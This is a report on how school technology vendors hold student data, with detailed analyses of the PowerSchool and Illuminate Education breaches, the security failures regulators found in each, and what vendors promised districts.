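# Student data held by school technology vendors: breaches, law, vetting and the effect of AI agents

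## What student data vendors hold and how it reaches them

Student data is the information schools collect about their students, including names, home addresses, grades, attendance, health notes, disability status and discipline. Schools in the United States and Canada keep most of it in software run by outside companies and nonprofits, known as vendors. Their customer is usually the district, the public body that runs a group of schools and signs their software contracts (in Canada, usually a school board). A few vendors hold nearly everything that thousands of schools record about their students. Many more offer a single product, such as a quiz maker or a maths game, and hold a few facts about each child. Nearly all the counts and surveys below are American, and they cover K-12 schooling (kindergarten to the end of high school) unless noted otherwise.

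### One child's record in five systems

Josie Pruitt, an invented student, is nine and has an asthma inhaler and a special education plan for dyslexia. When she moves into a new district in August, a school clerk types her details into the student information system (SIS), the district's main database of enrolment, contact, attendance, health and grade records.

A student can use dozens of products in a year. To avoid entering names into each one by hand, a district can pay for a rostering service, of which Clever and ClassLink are the best known in the US. Typically once a night, the service reads the class lists in the student information system (SIS) and creates or updates accounts in the other products. It usually handles login too, so the student signs in once and the service confirms their identity to each product. The district chooses which fields each product receives, and a hurried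 administrator can send more than a product needs. For example, OneRoster, a common format for these transfers, has an optional demographics file with birth date, sex, race and place of birth.

One of the products is a learning management system (LMS), such as Canvas, where teachers set coursework and students hand it in. Another belongs to the contractor that runs the state's annual tests. The contractor needs more than Josie's name because US federal law requires states to report results separately for groups such as students with disabilities, and her plan entitles her to extra time. The last is a small reading app that her teacher likes. It may get its class list from the rostering service, or the teacher may type in the names.

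| System | What it receives about Josie | What it adds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | Legal name, birth date, address, guardians and custody notes, home language, race, immunisations, asthma, dyslexia plan | Student number, attendance, grades, discipline | Office staff, nurse, counsellor, her teachers, guardians through a portal, district administrators, vendor support staff |
| Rostering service | Name, student number, school email, grade level, classes, teachers; sometimes birth date, race or guardian contacts | Username, a log of the products she opens | District administrators and the service's staff; connected products see the fields switched on for them |
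| LMS | Name, email, student number, classes | Essays, marks, teachers' comments, messages | Her teachers, guardians with accounts, administrators, vendor staff, add-on tools |
| Testing contractor | Name, state student number, birth date, race, disability and language status, extra time | Answers and scores | Test coordinators, the state education department, the contractor's staff |
| Reading app | Name, grade level, teacher, perhaps an email address | Reading level, minutes spent, perhaps recordings of her voice | Her teacher, the app's staff, companies whose servers or code the app uses |

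The details vary by district, but two patterns in the table hold fairly generally. Each system adds its own data, so the copies soon differ from the original. Sensitive information also gets into systems through free text, even when nobody has sent the field that contains it. For example, the LMS never receives the field with Josie's diagnosis, but a teacher who writes "take the extra time your dyslexia plan gives you" under her essay has put the diagnosis there.

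In the last column, a credential is anything that lets a person or program into a system, such as a username and password, a digital key, or a token (a string of characters that one program sends to another). Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code on a phone. Remote support access lets a vendor's staff enter a customer's system to maintain it. In December 2024, a thief with one stolen login used it to get into PowerSchool's customer databases. Some of the readers are programs, such as the rostering service, which holds a credential for the SIS and uses it at night with no human present. A newer kind of reader is the AI agent, an AI model that carries out tasks by using software, websites or other tools with little step-by-step direction. If Josie's teacher lets one into the gradebook to draft progress reports, it can typically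 read whatever her own account can.

When Josie moves away, the clerk marks her as inactive in the SIS. The four other copies of her data remain until somebody deletes them, and the deadline for that depends largely on the district's contracts.

### How many tools a district uses

The average US district accessed 2,982 distinct digital tools in the 2024-25 school year, according to eSchool News' *Districts are more selective about edtech tools*. That was nearly 9 percent more than the 2,739 in eSchool News' *Edtech Top 40 reveals increase in unique digital tool use* (2024). Both numbers come from LearnPlatform, which shows districts what software their staff and students open. The newer figure is from Instructure's *The EdTech Top 40*, which draws on the logged activity of 3.7 million students and 546,000 educators across more than 10,200 products from September 2024 to May 2025. This appears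 to be the latest K-12 count, since Instructure's 2026 *EdTech Top 40* covers higher education.

The district total of 2,982 tools is based on engagements, meaning uses of a product. LearnPlatform logs these in browsers and on mobile devices, as EdWeek Market Brief's *Districts Using More Tech Tools Overall, But Individual Educators Taking Up Fewer* explained of an earlier edition. An engagement doesn't show that the district has a contract with the product's maker, or that the maker holds a record with a child's name on it. A free typing game that one class opens in one lesson, without logging in, may well count. The average student used 48 tools over the year and the average educator 50. The district total is much larger because schools, grades and teachers choose different tools. In 2022-23 the district total rose 1.7 percent while the number of tools per educator fell by nearly 20 percent.

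The publisher also has a commercial interest in a high count. Instructure, which makes Canvas, is itself a large vendor of school software, and it sells LearnPlatform to districts that want to manage the many tools they use. Still, the count is based on logs, which are more reliable than people's memories of what they used.

App counts depend heavily on how apps are counted. *Utah EdTech App Data Collection and Sharing* (Keith, Giboney and colleagues, 2025) found a little over 3,000 apps in use across the entire state, about as many as LearnPlatform reports for one average district. Utah law requires each district and charter school to keep a list of the third parties that receive identifiable student data and the purpose of each transfer. A national count based on such lists would measure exposure far better than a count of tools opened.

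A list of that kind won't include everything teachers sign up for on their own. Kelso, Soneji and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Shadow IT Use and Adoption in Educational Institutions*, surveyed 375 US educators, 251 in K-12 and the rest in higher education, about tools their institutions had not provided. They named 494 different apps, but only 24 educators mentioned security or privacy as a reason for choosing one. Student data was kept on personal devices by 231 of the educators, and 127 had cloud backups of those devices, so records like Josie's reading scores can end up with yet another company. The study can't show how common this is, because it included only people who had used such tools and asked each of them to list at least three.

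The vendors' size is harder to establish. LearnPlatform's data covers 10,200 products, which suggests that many are minor, but a giant company can own a minor product.

### How much data the apps pass on

In 2022 the nonprofit Internet Safety Labs examined the apps that 663 schools required or recommended, 13 schools from each state and the District of Columbia. It concluded that 96 percent of the apps shared children's personal information with third parties without the knowledge or consent of users or schools, as THE Journal's *96% of School Apps Send Kids’ Personal Data* (2022) reported. According to slides by the group's director, LeVasseur (2026), in *Testimony for Vermont H.650*, the group identified 1,722 apps and scored 1,357 of them. It rated 1,066 of the scored apps, or 78 percent, "Do Not Use", its worst category.

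Education Week (2023) pointed out that the testers could get only the off-the-shelf versions of the apps, which anyone can download. A version that a district licenses may behave better, because a contract can forbid the sharing, so the 96 percent figure doesn't describe the software that districts buy. But the group estimated that eight in ten of the apps that schools recommend to students are off-the-shelf, and Internet Safety Labs' *2022 K-12 Edtech Benchmark Revisited* (2025) found that unvetted off-the-shelf apps outnumbered licensed ones two to one.

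Keith and colleagues tested more directly whether vendors keep to their privacy agreements. They chose 100 of Utah's apps, some with signed agreements and some without, and recorded the traffic that left the device while each app ran, using a dummy student account where the app needed a login. Then they compared the fields in that traffic with those the vendor had agreed to collect. Many vendors complied. Some collected fields outside their agreements and sent them to third parties, including advertisers. For a further group, the wording was so vague that the researchers thought lawyers should review it. Most of the vendors they contacted responded well, though some ignored them. The 100 apps weren't a random sample, so the results can't be used to estimate a rate for the state. The method also records only traffic that leaves the child's device, so it misses transfers between servers, such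 as a nightly transfer from the SIS or anything a vendor later passes on from its own database.

This kind of sharing differs from a breach because nobody has broken in, and the third party may be doing routine work such as counting app crashes. But each recipient is another company from which the data could be stolen.

### Why one failure reaches many districts, and why a child's record keeps its value

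A vendor runs the same code for all its districts, often on shared servers, and its engineers use the same internal tools to support every customer. This makes the software affordable, but it also means that one flaw, or one employee's credential, can expose the records of hundreds of districts at once. Josie's district can require MFA for every teacher and still lose her record through a support worker at the vendor. A rostering service adds a further risk because it holds credentials for its customers' databases and signs users in to many other products. The small reading app holds much less about each child, but a company of five people may have nobody whose job is security.

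The record keeps its value because so little in it can change. A bank can cancel a stolen card the same day, but Josie can't change her birth date or medical history. If the district recorded her Social Security number, which US lenders use to identify borrowers, she will probably have that for life too. A nine-year-old normally has no credit history and no reason to check for one, so somebody who opens accounts in her name may go unnoticed until she applies for a student loan or a first flat nine or ten years later. Notes on disability, discipline or custody can also embarrass or endanger a family, whatever the child's age.

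School technology leaders may underrate the risk to student data. *2025 State of EdTech District Leadership* (2025), a survey by their professional association, CoSN, drew 645 responses and found that only 13 percent rated unauthorised disclosure of student data as a high risk for their district. CoSN remarked that the ratings did not seem to account for the data's value to criminals.

### How common incidents are

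The most recent broad survey is *The State of K-12 Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), from the Center for Internet Security (CIS). CIS is a nonprofit that runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a security service for state and local public bodies. CIS and MS-ISAC surveyed 426 school IT and security practitioners in August and September 2026. In the previous 12 months, 51 percent had a cyber incident, 22 percent had teaching disrupted and 2 percent closed schools, according to *Stolen staff logins are spreading attacks between K-12 school districts* (Zorz, 2026). *Cybersecurity incidents hit over 50% of schools and districts in past year* (Merod, 2026) reports that about a third had an incident that affected operations.

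The incidents counted in this survey did not necessarily involve stolen student records. When asked about their most common incidents, 87 percent named phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into giving up a login, and the takeover of email accounts. The 426 people who chose to respond may also not be representative of the country's districts. People with a recent incident may be more likely to answer, and people without the staff to notice one may report none. Two-thirds of those surveyed had only one or two people responsible for cybersecurity.

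MS-ISAC's own records do not depend on memory. Merod reports that during the 2025-26 school year it handled over 11,600 incidents that needed escalation at the 1,764 school organisations using its services, an average of between six and seven each. It also warned 808 of its 6,116 K-12 members that their staff accounts or credentials were circulating on underground markets. Attackers use such accounts to write to the owners' contacts in other districts, and the messages tend to get past filters because they come from a real colleague's address. In the survey, 83 percent of districts had deployed MFA, which makes a stolen password much less useful, although a district can deploy it for only some accounts.

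These numbers can't be combined with earlier ones to show a trend. CIS (2025) reported that 82 percent of reporting schools had experienced "cyber threat impacts", but its figure covered 18 months and used a different definition. THE Journal's *3 in 4 Administrators Expect a Security Incident to Impact Their School* (2025) describes a survey by Clever, the rostering company, in which 36 percent of more than 500 administrators reported attacks, up from 31 percent a year earlier. All these figures depend mainly on what schools could see for themselves. If a district's records are stolen from a vendor, the district may see nothing unusual on its own network and may learn of the theft only when the vendor writes.

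## How one stolen login opened PowerSchool's customer databases

PowerSchool is an American company whose student information system is used across North America. On 7 January 2025 it told districts in the United States and Canada that somebody had copied student and staff records from their databases. The attacker, a 19-year-old student whom a US judge later sentenced to prison, had logged in with a support worker's username and password. School systems kept running throughout, and PowerSchool learned of the theft only when it received a ransom demand by email on 28 December 2024.

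Most of the public evidence comes from CrowdStrike, the security firm PowerSchool hired to examine its logs, and from the information and privacy commissioners of Alberta and Ontario, who oversee how public bodies handle personal data. CrowdStrike's monitoring products were already running on PowerSchool's systems during the theft and missed the intrusion, so the firm was partly reviewing its own work. The commissioners obtained contracts, audit reports and written answers, but they relied heavily on what PowerSchool told them, and some of its answers changed.

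### From the support portal to the student tables

The support worker was a subcontractor based outside the United States, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025). PowerSchool first described this person to the commissioner as a former contractor, then as a former subcontractor. After reading a draft of the findings, it said the contract had ended only in January 2025, which would mean the worker was still active during the theft. The commissioner could not confirm this. PowerSchool's experts never established how the attacker got the password.

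The stolen credential gave access to PowerSource, PowerSchool's customer support portal. District staff used the portal to download technical documents and ask for help, and PowerSchool's engineers used it to connect to a customer's student information system (SIS) and fix problems. Alberta's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner noted in *Investigation into the PowerSchool Breach* (2025) that anyone on the internet could reach the login page. An engineer needed only a password to log in.

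Each district has its own copy of the SIS, with its own database and web address. A maintenance function in PowerSource let an engineer connect to a district's copy by entering its address, if that copy had remote support switched on. PowerSchool told Alberta's commissioner that the attacker could work out the addresses from information available online. The commissioner found that the SIS required a separate login, but that the attacker got in with the same username and password because the support worker had one set for both systems.

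CrowdStrike's *Interim Fact Sheet* (2025) dates the first connection to a customer's SIS to 19 December 2024 at 19:43 UTC. The attacker set up a script, a list of commands that a computer runs automatically, to copy two tables from one database after another. A database table is like a spreadsheet, with a row for each person and a column for each fact. The Students table covered current students and, in many districts, former ones going back decades. The Teachers table covered staff. The last connection was on 28 December at 06:31, and PowerSchool disabled the account about 30 hours later.

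CrowdStrike found no evidence of malware, a hidden way back in, or any access beyond what PowerSource's web pages offered. The attacker seems to have used the maintenance function much as an engineer would, but on far more databases. This probably helps explain why CrowdStrike's software, which monitors computers for malicious programs and suspicious behaviour, raised no alarm.

### The same login in August and September

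Somebody had already logged in to PowerSource with the worker's credential between 16 August and 17 September 2024, according to CrowdStrike's final report, which SecurityWeek quoted in *PowerSchool Portal Compromised Months Before Massive Data Breach*. CrowdStrike did not find enough evidence to attribute these earlier logins to the December attacker.

PowerSource's logs show that somebody got into the portal, but only the separate logs of each SIS could show whether that person went on to open customers' databases. By the time CrowdStrike looked, those logs no longer went back far enough. PowerSchool told Ontario's commissioner that the August activity fell outside its retention period. The commissioner did not publish the length of that period, but the last September login came 102 days before PowerSchool discovered the theft, so the surviving SIS logs apparently covered less than three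 and a half months. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends keeping such logs for at least six months, which would have been long enough to settle the question, and critical ones for 13.

The earlier intruder may have been the same attacker looking around, or someone else who had bought or stolen the same password. If it was someone else and they copied records, they may have a second set of the data that PowerSchool's ransom payment did not cover.

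CrowdStrike's evidence points to logins within a period of about a month, then three months with no recorded misuse, then just over eight days of theft. Some accounts have guessed at what the evidence leaves out. *PowerSchool data breach investigation reveals earlier security breach*, published by teiss, attributed the August, September and December logins to the same hackers. Ontario's commissioner wrote of four months of undetected unauthorised activity.

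### Why districts with their own servers lost data too

The attacker also got into systems that districts hosted themselves. Of the 33 Alberta bodies that reported the breach, four hosted the SIS on their own premises and one ran it in a cloud account that it managed. In Ontario, two of 21 hosted it themselves.

The maintenance function could reach a district's copy of the SIS whether PowerSchool or the district hosted it. Ontario's commissioner found that PowerSchool's engineers had the same access privileges on both kinds of server. A district that hosted its own system told Alberta's commissioner that doing so had "made no difference". The district could in principle have blocked the connection at its own firewall, but its staff did not know the connection existed.

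PowerSchool's own investigators later used the same remote support access to enter districts' systems. Some North Dakota districts found a remote support connection in their logs with the case number "audit". NDIT EduTech's *FAQ on PowerSchool Cybersecurity Incident* explained that PowerSchool was collecting logs from districts that the attacker had probably reached.

Whether the attacker could reach a customer's database depended on the customer's remote support setting. PowerSchool told Ontario's commissioner that customers who had not left remote support "always on" were unaffected, but the commissioner noted that the attacker also reached some who had allowed it only for a limited period that overlapped with the theft.

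### Who left remote support on?

Alberta's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner asked the five districts that hosted their own SIS how the connection had worked, and published statements from four. One described an on/off setting with no expiry date, which was on at the time of the breach, and said it could not tell when it had been switched on. Another understood that "on" had previously been PowerSchool's default. A third said none of its staff had known about or used the function. The fourth knew it had an open route for PowerSchool's engineers, though each connection ended when the engineer finished the job.

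Three of the districts also described getting support through a temporary connection. An employee downloaded a remote access program and authorised an engineer to connect, and the connection closed when the work was done. So at least some districts had a permanent route open that they did not need for support.

PowerSchool disputed the commissioner's draft conclusion that remote support had been on by default. It said the setting was on for only the first 30 days after a customer installed a new copy of the SIS, then switched off, and only the customer could turn it on again. PowerSchool said it had advised customers to keep it off unless they needed support. It gave Ontario's commissioner a slightly different account, in which the default was "off" and customers could turn the setting on for a range of dates or choose "always on". By either account, a district whose setting was still on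 years after installation had chosen to have it on.

Alberta's commissioner, Diane McLeod, was not persuaded and concluded that the setting was much more likely to have been always on by default. Some of her reasoning is weaker than that conclusion suggests. She relied on the setting being on at every affected district, but the attacker could get in only where it was on, so this would be true whatever the default was. She also thought the scale of the breach made PowerSchool's account hard to believe, citing more than 60 million people affected. That number comes from press reports, and even if it is right, assessing her argument would require knowing how many customers had the setting off, which neither commissioner published. PowerSchool's list of corrective actions included removing the "always on" option, which confirms that customers could leave the route open indefinitely, but not that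 this was the default.

The districts' own statements are better evidence, though there are only four and one is hedged with "apparently". They may also be compatible with PowerSchool's account, which described the default for new installations at the time of the breach. If an earlier version had left remote support on by default, a district that installed it years ago and never checked the setting could have had an open route without anyone there choosing it. This is a guess, but dated records of the setting in each database could test it, if any survive.

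McLeod also found that, whoever was right, even 30 days of open access fell below the industry standards PowerSchool had promised to follow, because a vendor should switch off functions that a customer isn't using. This seems correct. A clerk setting up a new SIS has little reason to look for a remote support setting, so the vendor's default will often determine whether remote access stays on.

### Passwords, permissions and monitoring

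PowerSchool told Ontario's commissioner that its own staff did not need MFA to log in to PowerSource. The portal was old, other systems depended on it, and it was not designed to support MFA. The company's access policy required MFA on "any system which supports MFA", so a system too old to support it could be exempt, however sensitive the data behind it. Within about two months of the breach, PowerSchool had put PowerSource behind its virtual private network (VPN), a protected connection that already required MFA. The portal's age seems unlikely to have prevented the same step a year earlier.

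Ontario's privacy commissioner concluded that the student information system (SIS) itself had multi-factor authentication (MFA), but Alberta's found that PowerSchool had failed to use MFA for either PowerSource or the SIS databases in the cloud. Either way, the attacker evidently didn't have to pass a second check on the maintenance route.

The password had ten characters, nine lowercase letters and one digit. PowerSchool called it complex, but Alberta's commissioner called it weak and said that publicly available tools could easily crack it. She also faulted PowerSchool's eight-character minimum, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires 15 characters where a password is the only check. But that requirement comes from NIST's 2025 guidance. The 2017 guidance in force during the breach set the minimum at eight. Both editions advise against some of the rules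 that she found missing, such as requiring a mix of character types and regular password changes. There is no evidence that anybody guessed or cracked this password, and a longer one would not have helped if the attacker took it from the worker's computer or tricked the worker into revealing it.

The account's broad access was a more serious weakness. PowerSchool barred its system administrators from logging in remotely with their most powerful accounts. They had to log in with an ordinary account first, then use a separate credential for administrative work. In her draft, McLeod concluded that PowerSchool had broken this rule. PowerSchool replied that the worker was a support engineer whose access was "limited" and "task-specific". She accepted that the worker was not a system administrator but found that the policy had no rule for support accounts, which she thought was probably why one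 password worked in both places. Whatever the worker's job title, an account that can open the student database of any district with remote support switched on needs at least as much protection as an administrator's.

McLeod's further finding that PowerSchool had not properly separated PowerSource from the SIS is less convincing. PowerSource ran on Amazon's cloud and the SIS on Microsoft's, and she suggested that the attacker could move from one to the other because the networks were joined or the barriers between them had failed. But the maintenance function was meant to let engineers reach customers' databases from PowerSource, and CrowdStrike found no evidence that the attacker went beyond it. Stronger barriers elsewhere in the network would not have helped while anyone with the password could use that function.

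PowerSchool had a round-the-clock security operations centre, CrowdStrike's software and a team that searched for intruders. None of them stopped one support account from copying tables out of one customer database after another for more than a week over the Christmas holidays. Ontario's commissioner listed the failure to detect this among the causes of the breach. Monitoring isn't among the nine deficiencies in McLeod's formal finding, but one of PowerSchool's later fixes was to send its security centre alerts based on PowerSource's access logs, which suggests that staff there had not been receiving them before. The company's 2024 security audit and penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in, covered the SIS but not PowerSource.

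### Records of districts that had already left

One Alberta school division lost records from a system it had stopped using more than three years earlier. In March 2021, the division told PowerSchool that its contract would end that August. In July 2022, a technician noticed that the division's student information system was still online and asked PowerSchool to take it down and purge the data. PowerSchool replied two weeks later that the decommissioning was complete. When the breach notice arrived in January 2025, the technician tried the old address and could still get in.

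PowerSchool shut the system down within days. The division asked whether its data was therefore no longer live and accessible, and told Alberta's commissioner that PowerSchool had not answered. She could not establish whether PowerSchool had deleted the records. She thought neither side had handled the deletion properly. The division's notice of termination did not mention the data, but she still held PowerSchool to its contractual duty to delete it.

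A similar thing happened to Prairie Spirit School Division in Saskatchewan. It ended its contract in 2022, found in January 2024 that its system was still live, and then lost data in the breach. PowerSchool told McLeod that it had not yet removed all the data of "certain former customers" because of "unintentional implementation gaps", but did not say how many customers this affected. A former customer can easily miss such a gap because its staff have no reason to log in, and they would have had no reason to check the remote support setting.

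### How many people, and what the attacker took

The best-known totals for the breach, 62.4 million students and 9.5 million educators, are the least reliable. They match the attackers' claim to have stolen the data of 72 million people, which teiss attributed to the news site BleepingComputer and which PowerSchool had not confirmed. US prosecutors cited similar numbers, more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers, but they were describing what the attacker had threatened to leak. The Canadian numbers come from regulators, who relied largely on reports from affected public bodies.

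| People affected | Where | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| 62.4 million students and 9.5 million educators | Worldwide | The attackers |
| About 5.2 million | Canada | Ontario's commissioner |
| About 3.86 million | Ontario | Ontario's commissioner, who investigated 20 school boards and the education ministry |
| Over 700,000 | Alberta | Alberta's commissioner, from the reports of 33 bodies |

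The Alberta number may be too low because the law did not require public bodies to report breaches. In Newfoundland and Labrador, where every school uses PowerSchool, the attacker reached the data of more than 285,000 people, according to CJME.

The totals are so large partly because the Students tables held people who had left school long ago. The oldest records at Peel District School Board, near Toronto, date from 1965, and those at the Toronto District School Board from 1985. Student records in Newfoundland and Labrador went back to 1995 (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner, 2026, *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001*). So the attackers' claim could be roughly right even though PowerSchool says its products serve about 60 million students and only some of its customers were affected.

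PowerSchool (2025) told customers that the data taken varied by person because districts had different requirements. The list below combines what districts told the two commissioners with SecurityWeek's report that the data included US Social Security numbers.

| Group | Fields commonly taken | Fields taken in some districts |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Name, birth date, gender, address, phone number, student number, school, grade level | Medical alerts, custody alerts, health card number, Social Security or social insurance number, Indigenous status, references to special education plans, discipline notes, locker combination |
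| Parents and guardians | Name, phone number, address | Email address, custody arrangements |
| Staff | Name, employee number, work email address, school | Home address and phone number, social insurance number |

PowerSchool argued that Alberta's districts had overstated the loss. It said the attacker had copied only two tables, which had no fields for health card numbers, custody agreements or teachers' income. It may be partly right, since one district's list includes photographs, incident reports and academic records, and looks more like an inventory of its whole SIS than of two tables. But in Newfoundland and Labrador the breach did include health card numbers, 244,917 of them from student records. The commissioner there found that the province had no authority to collect or keep them.

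The two sides also disagreed about medical information. PowerSchool said that the medical alert field held only short notes such as "peanut allergy", and that most entries were blank or said "none". One Alberta body found something in that field in 105,884 of 593,517 student records, about 18 percent, so most were indeed blank. But some entries included diagnoses and medication, and 15,564 records had a guardian alert, such as a note that a court order or custody agreement existed. A custody note beside a home address could be especially dangerous for a parent hiding from a violent former partner.

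### What PowerSchool changed

PowerSchool told the two commissioners that after the breach it had:

- required MFA for all staff and contractors who enter its products, through a VPN, a single company login or a virtual desktop
- moved the maintenance function out of PowerSource to a separate platform with mandatory MFA
- removed the "always on" option, so that a district's administrator now sets how long remote support stays open, up to 30 days
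- introduced three levels of internal approval for maintenance access, and narrower roles such as view-only
- limited how many customers' databases one person can open in 24 hours
- sent alerts based on PowerSource's access logs to its security centre
- written a policy for closing former customers' systems, with a certificate to confirm that it has destroyed the data.

These changes address most of the weaknesses the attacker used. The list given to Ontario's commissioner was longer, but some of the extra items were not new. Two of them, software that monitors computers for threats and a round-the-clock threat-hunting service, were in place before the breach, according to CrowdStrike. PowerSchool had already promised another, encryption of stored data, in its contracts. This protects against someone who steals a disk or a raw database file, but it does little against someone who logs in,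 because the software decrypts the records for any user with permission to see them.

There was also little independent proof of the changes when the commissioners reported in November 2025. Ontario's commissioner had asked for every revised policy but received only one, an incident response procedure with limited edits. PowerSchool had separately agreed to give Canada's federal privacy commissioner evidence of further security work between July 2025 and March 2026.

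The 30-day limit still leaves enough time for a theft like this one, which took less than nine days. A district that had opened a 30-day window in mid-December 2024 would have been exposed throughout the theft. Alberta's commissioner recommended a stricter rule, under which districts open access only on demand and it closes as soon as the engineer finishes.

### Which control would have stopped which step

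| Step | Control that would have stopped it | What could still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in to PowerSource with a stolen password | MFA on the portal | The attacker might also have controlled the worker's computer |
| Connecting to a district's SIS | Remote support off unless the district opens it for a repair | Districts with a repair under way would have been exposed |
| Logging in again at the SIS | A separate credential for the SIS | The attacker might have stolen both |
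| Repeating this across many districts | A low daily limit on the databases one engineer can open | The attacker would still have reached a few each day |
| Copying whole tables | A support role that cannot export records in bulk | The attacker could have read records on screen |
| Continuing for more than eight days | An alert on unusual use of PowerSource, and somebody to act on it | Some data would have gone before anyone responded |
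| Taking former customers' records | Deletion when the contract ends | Current customers would still have lost theirs |

MFA on PowerSource would probably have stopped the attack earliest, and PowerSchool could have added it without asking anything of its customers. McLeod reasoned that it would have kept the attacker out, but this is uncertain because nobody knows how the attacker got the password. Malware that steals passwords can often also steal the small file that keeps a user logged in, which sometimes lets an attacker skip MFA.

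The evidence is stronger for keeping remote support switched off. According to PowerSchool, the attacker had a working password but could not enter the databases of customers who had remote support off. This was also the only control in the table that a district could have applied by itself, by changing one setting, if someone there had known the setting existed.

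## Illuminate: a former employee's login, unencrypted records and late notice

Three years before the PowerSchool theft, an attacker used a former employee's login to copy the records of 10.1 million students from Illuminate Education, a California company. Schools used its software to take attendance, run tests, track behaviour and screen for learning disabilities, and the company said more than 17 million students relied on it. Some districts learned of the breach within three months, but others didn't find out for almost two years. In November 2025 Illuminate agreed to pay three states $5.1 million. On 5 June 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, finalised a ten-year order that did not include a fine.

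The details come from the FTC's *Complaint*, findings by New York officials and a lawsuit by California. Illuminate settled all three cases without admitting the allegations, so no court has tested them.

### A key that still worked after its owner had left

Illuminate kept the data for its IO Suite, a group of testing, attendance and analysis products, in Amazon's cloud. Staff and programs could get in with access keys, pairs of codes that work much like a username and password. On 27 December 2021 the attacker began trying five stolen keys. The fifth opened the IO account the next day, according to the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement that includes the state's findings. That key belonged to a former employee and carried administrator rights. The employee left in April 2018 according to the FTC, or in 2017 according to the California Attorney General's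 *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Nobody had disabled or replaced the key in the more than three and a half years since.

Illuminate never worked out how the attacker got the keys. Programmers had written three of the five keys into the company's source code. Staff later removed two of these from the code in use, but older versions containing them stayed in an online repository. Illuminate told New York that it had found no evidence of a break-in to the repository. New York's findings do not establish whether the former employee's key was one of the three.

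With administrator access, the attacker could create a new user account that bypassed MFA. The attacker also changed security settings, reset database passwords and copied 787 database backups. Illuminate kept the backups in the same part of its network as the live databases, so the attacker could reach both with one login.

The backups were in plain text. The FTC lists encryption among the fairly cheap measures that would probably have prevented the breach or reduced its impact. But, as in the PowerSchool case, encryption may do little against someone who logs in with permission to read the files. Here it would have helped only if the administrator's account could not also use the decryption keys. Disabling the old access key would have been simpler and more reliable, since none of the other four keys gave access to the IO account.

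### Forty-four alerts that nobody read

Amazon's threat detection tool, GuardDuty, was already running in the IO account on a limited basis. Between 27 December and 2 January it flagged 44 unusual events, all apparently caused by the attacker, but nobody at Illuminate reviewed them. According to the California Attorney General, GuardDuty could not alert security staff on its own, and Illuminate had not added a tool that could. The company also logged user activity but never checked the logs for suspicious behaviour. On about 5 January, while the attacker still had access, Illuminate switched GuardDuty on across all its Amazon accounts, apparently without noticing the events it had already flagged.

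Staff discovered the intrusion on 8 January, when the attacker began deleting parts of the system and several Illuminate websites went down. They identified the stolen key and cut off access within several hours, which suggests they could have stopped the attack much sooner if somebody had been reading the alerts. A quieter attacker who copied the backups and left might have gone unnoticed.

Illuminate paid a ransom, but the amount is not public. The attacker did not return all the data, and the company could not confirm that the attacker had deleted it or had kept no copies.

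### Diagnoses, home circumstances and records from 2011

The stolen data included names, birth dates, student numbers, email addresses, usernames and passwords. It also covered race, home language, foster care, homelessness, family income status, disability, special education and discipline. Some records in California showed that a child had autism, and others had a code for traumatic brain injury. Not every student's record had all of these.

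The regulators' lists do not include Social Security numbers. Identity theft is still possible, but the exposure of a diagnosis or disciplinary record may well be more harmful. Illuminate offered 12 months of identity monitoring, with credit monitoring for students over 18, but neither service addresses the exposure of a diagnosis.

Illuminate should have deleted some of the stolen data before the breach. The attacker took 2018-19 records belonging to an Illinois district that had never started using the IO product, and records from about 2011 to 2013 belonging to a former customer in New York. According to the FTC, Illuminate knew by 2021 that it had failed to delete data where its contracts required it. It had no retention policy until March 2022. Former PowerSchool customers later lost data in much the same way.

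### How specific was the warning of January 2020?

In January 2020 an outside firm assessed Illuminate's security and gave it a "C". The firm reported poor control of accounts, weak credentials, outdated software and insecure settings. Its February 2021 assessment found that Illuminate still had not fixed the problems with accounts and credentials. The FTC's position is that these findings gave Illuminate notice of the flaws that led to the breach.

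New York's findings suggest that the warning was less direct. The firm had examined Illuminate's internal systems outside the cloud. On one internal server, it found many accounts that seemed inactive and many passwords set never to expire, which it rated a "High risk". So nobody had warned Illuminate about the former administrator's key, or apparently about its Amazon accounts. But the firm had advised deleting accounts that people no longer needed, and a company that followed this advice everywhere would have found the key. Illuminate had another warning closer to the time of the breach, when its new director of data privacy and security, hired in October 2021, noted that its controls for detecting theft were inadequate.

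The same firm gave Illuminate an "A-" in April 2022, three months after the breach, but still rated several flaws as high risk. Illuminate did not enter those flaws in its tracking system until 15 July. An overall grade is evidently a poor guide to whether a company fixes the flaws its assessors find.

### What Illuminate promised districts

Illuminate told visitors to its website, "We protect your data like it's our own." That slogan is hard to test, but many of the promises in its contracts were precise.

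| Promise to districts or schools | What regulators found |
|---|---|
| Staff need two-factor authentication to reach student information (a New York City charter school, 2018) | Illuminate did not enforce MFA on its Amazon services until at least April 2022 |
| Encryption of student data in its custody (New York, 2020; similar terms in Connecticut and Colorado) | Records sat in plain text until at least January 2022 |
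| Automatic removal of accounts when employees leave (New York) | A former administrator's key still worked |
| No credentials written into source code (New York) | Three of the attacker's five keys had been in the code |
| Return or destruction of data when a contract ends (New York) | Illuminate failed to do this for at least three districts |
| Notice of a breach within as little as 24 hours (New York) or 48 hours (Connecticut) | Most schools heard between March and July 2022, some in October 2023 |

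Some of Illuminate's contracts with districts set short deadlines for notice, and its own internal procedure set a limit of 72 hours. In *FTC's Proposed Consent Order With Illuminate Education*, Jonathan Marashlian (2025), a lawyer whose firm advises companies on privacy, nevertheless blamed the two-year delay partly on a lack of enforceable deadlines and suggested that better contracts would have helped. But the districts lacked a way to find out that the company was breaking its promises before an attacker took advantage of it.

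Illuminate had also signed the Student Privacy Pledge, a set of public commitments run by the Future of Privacy Forum, an advocacy group. The company wrote in 2016 that its signature would give parents and educators confidence. The Forum removed Illuminate from the list of signatories in August 2022, seven months after the breach.

### Who heard, and when

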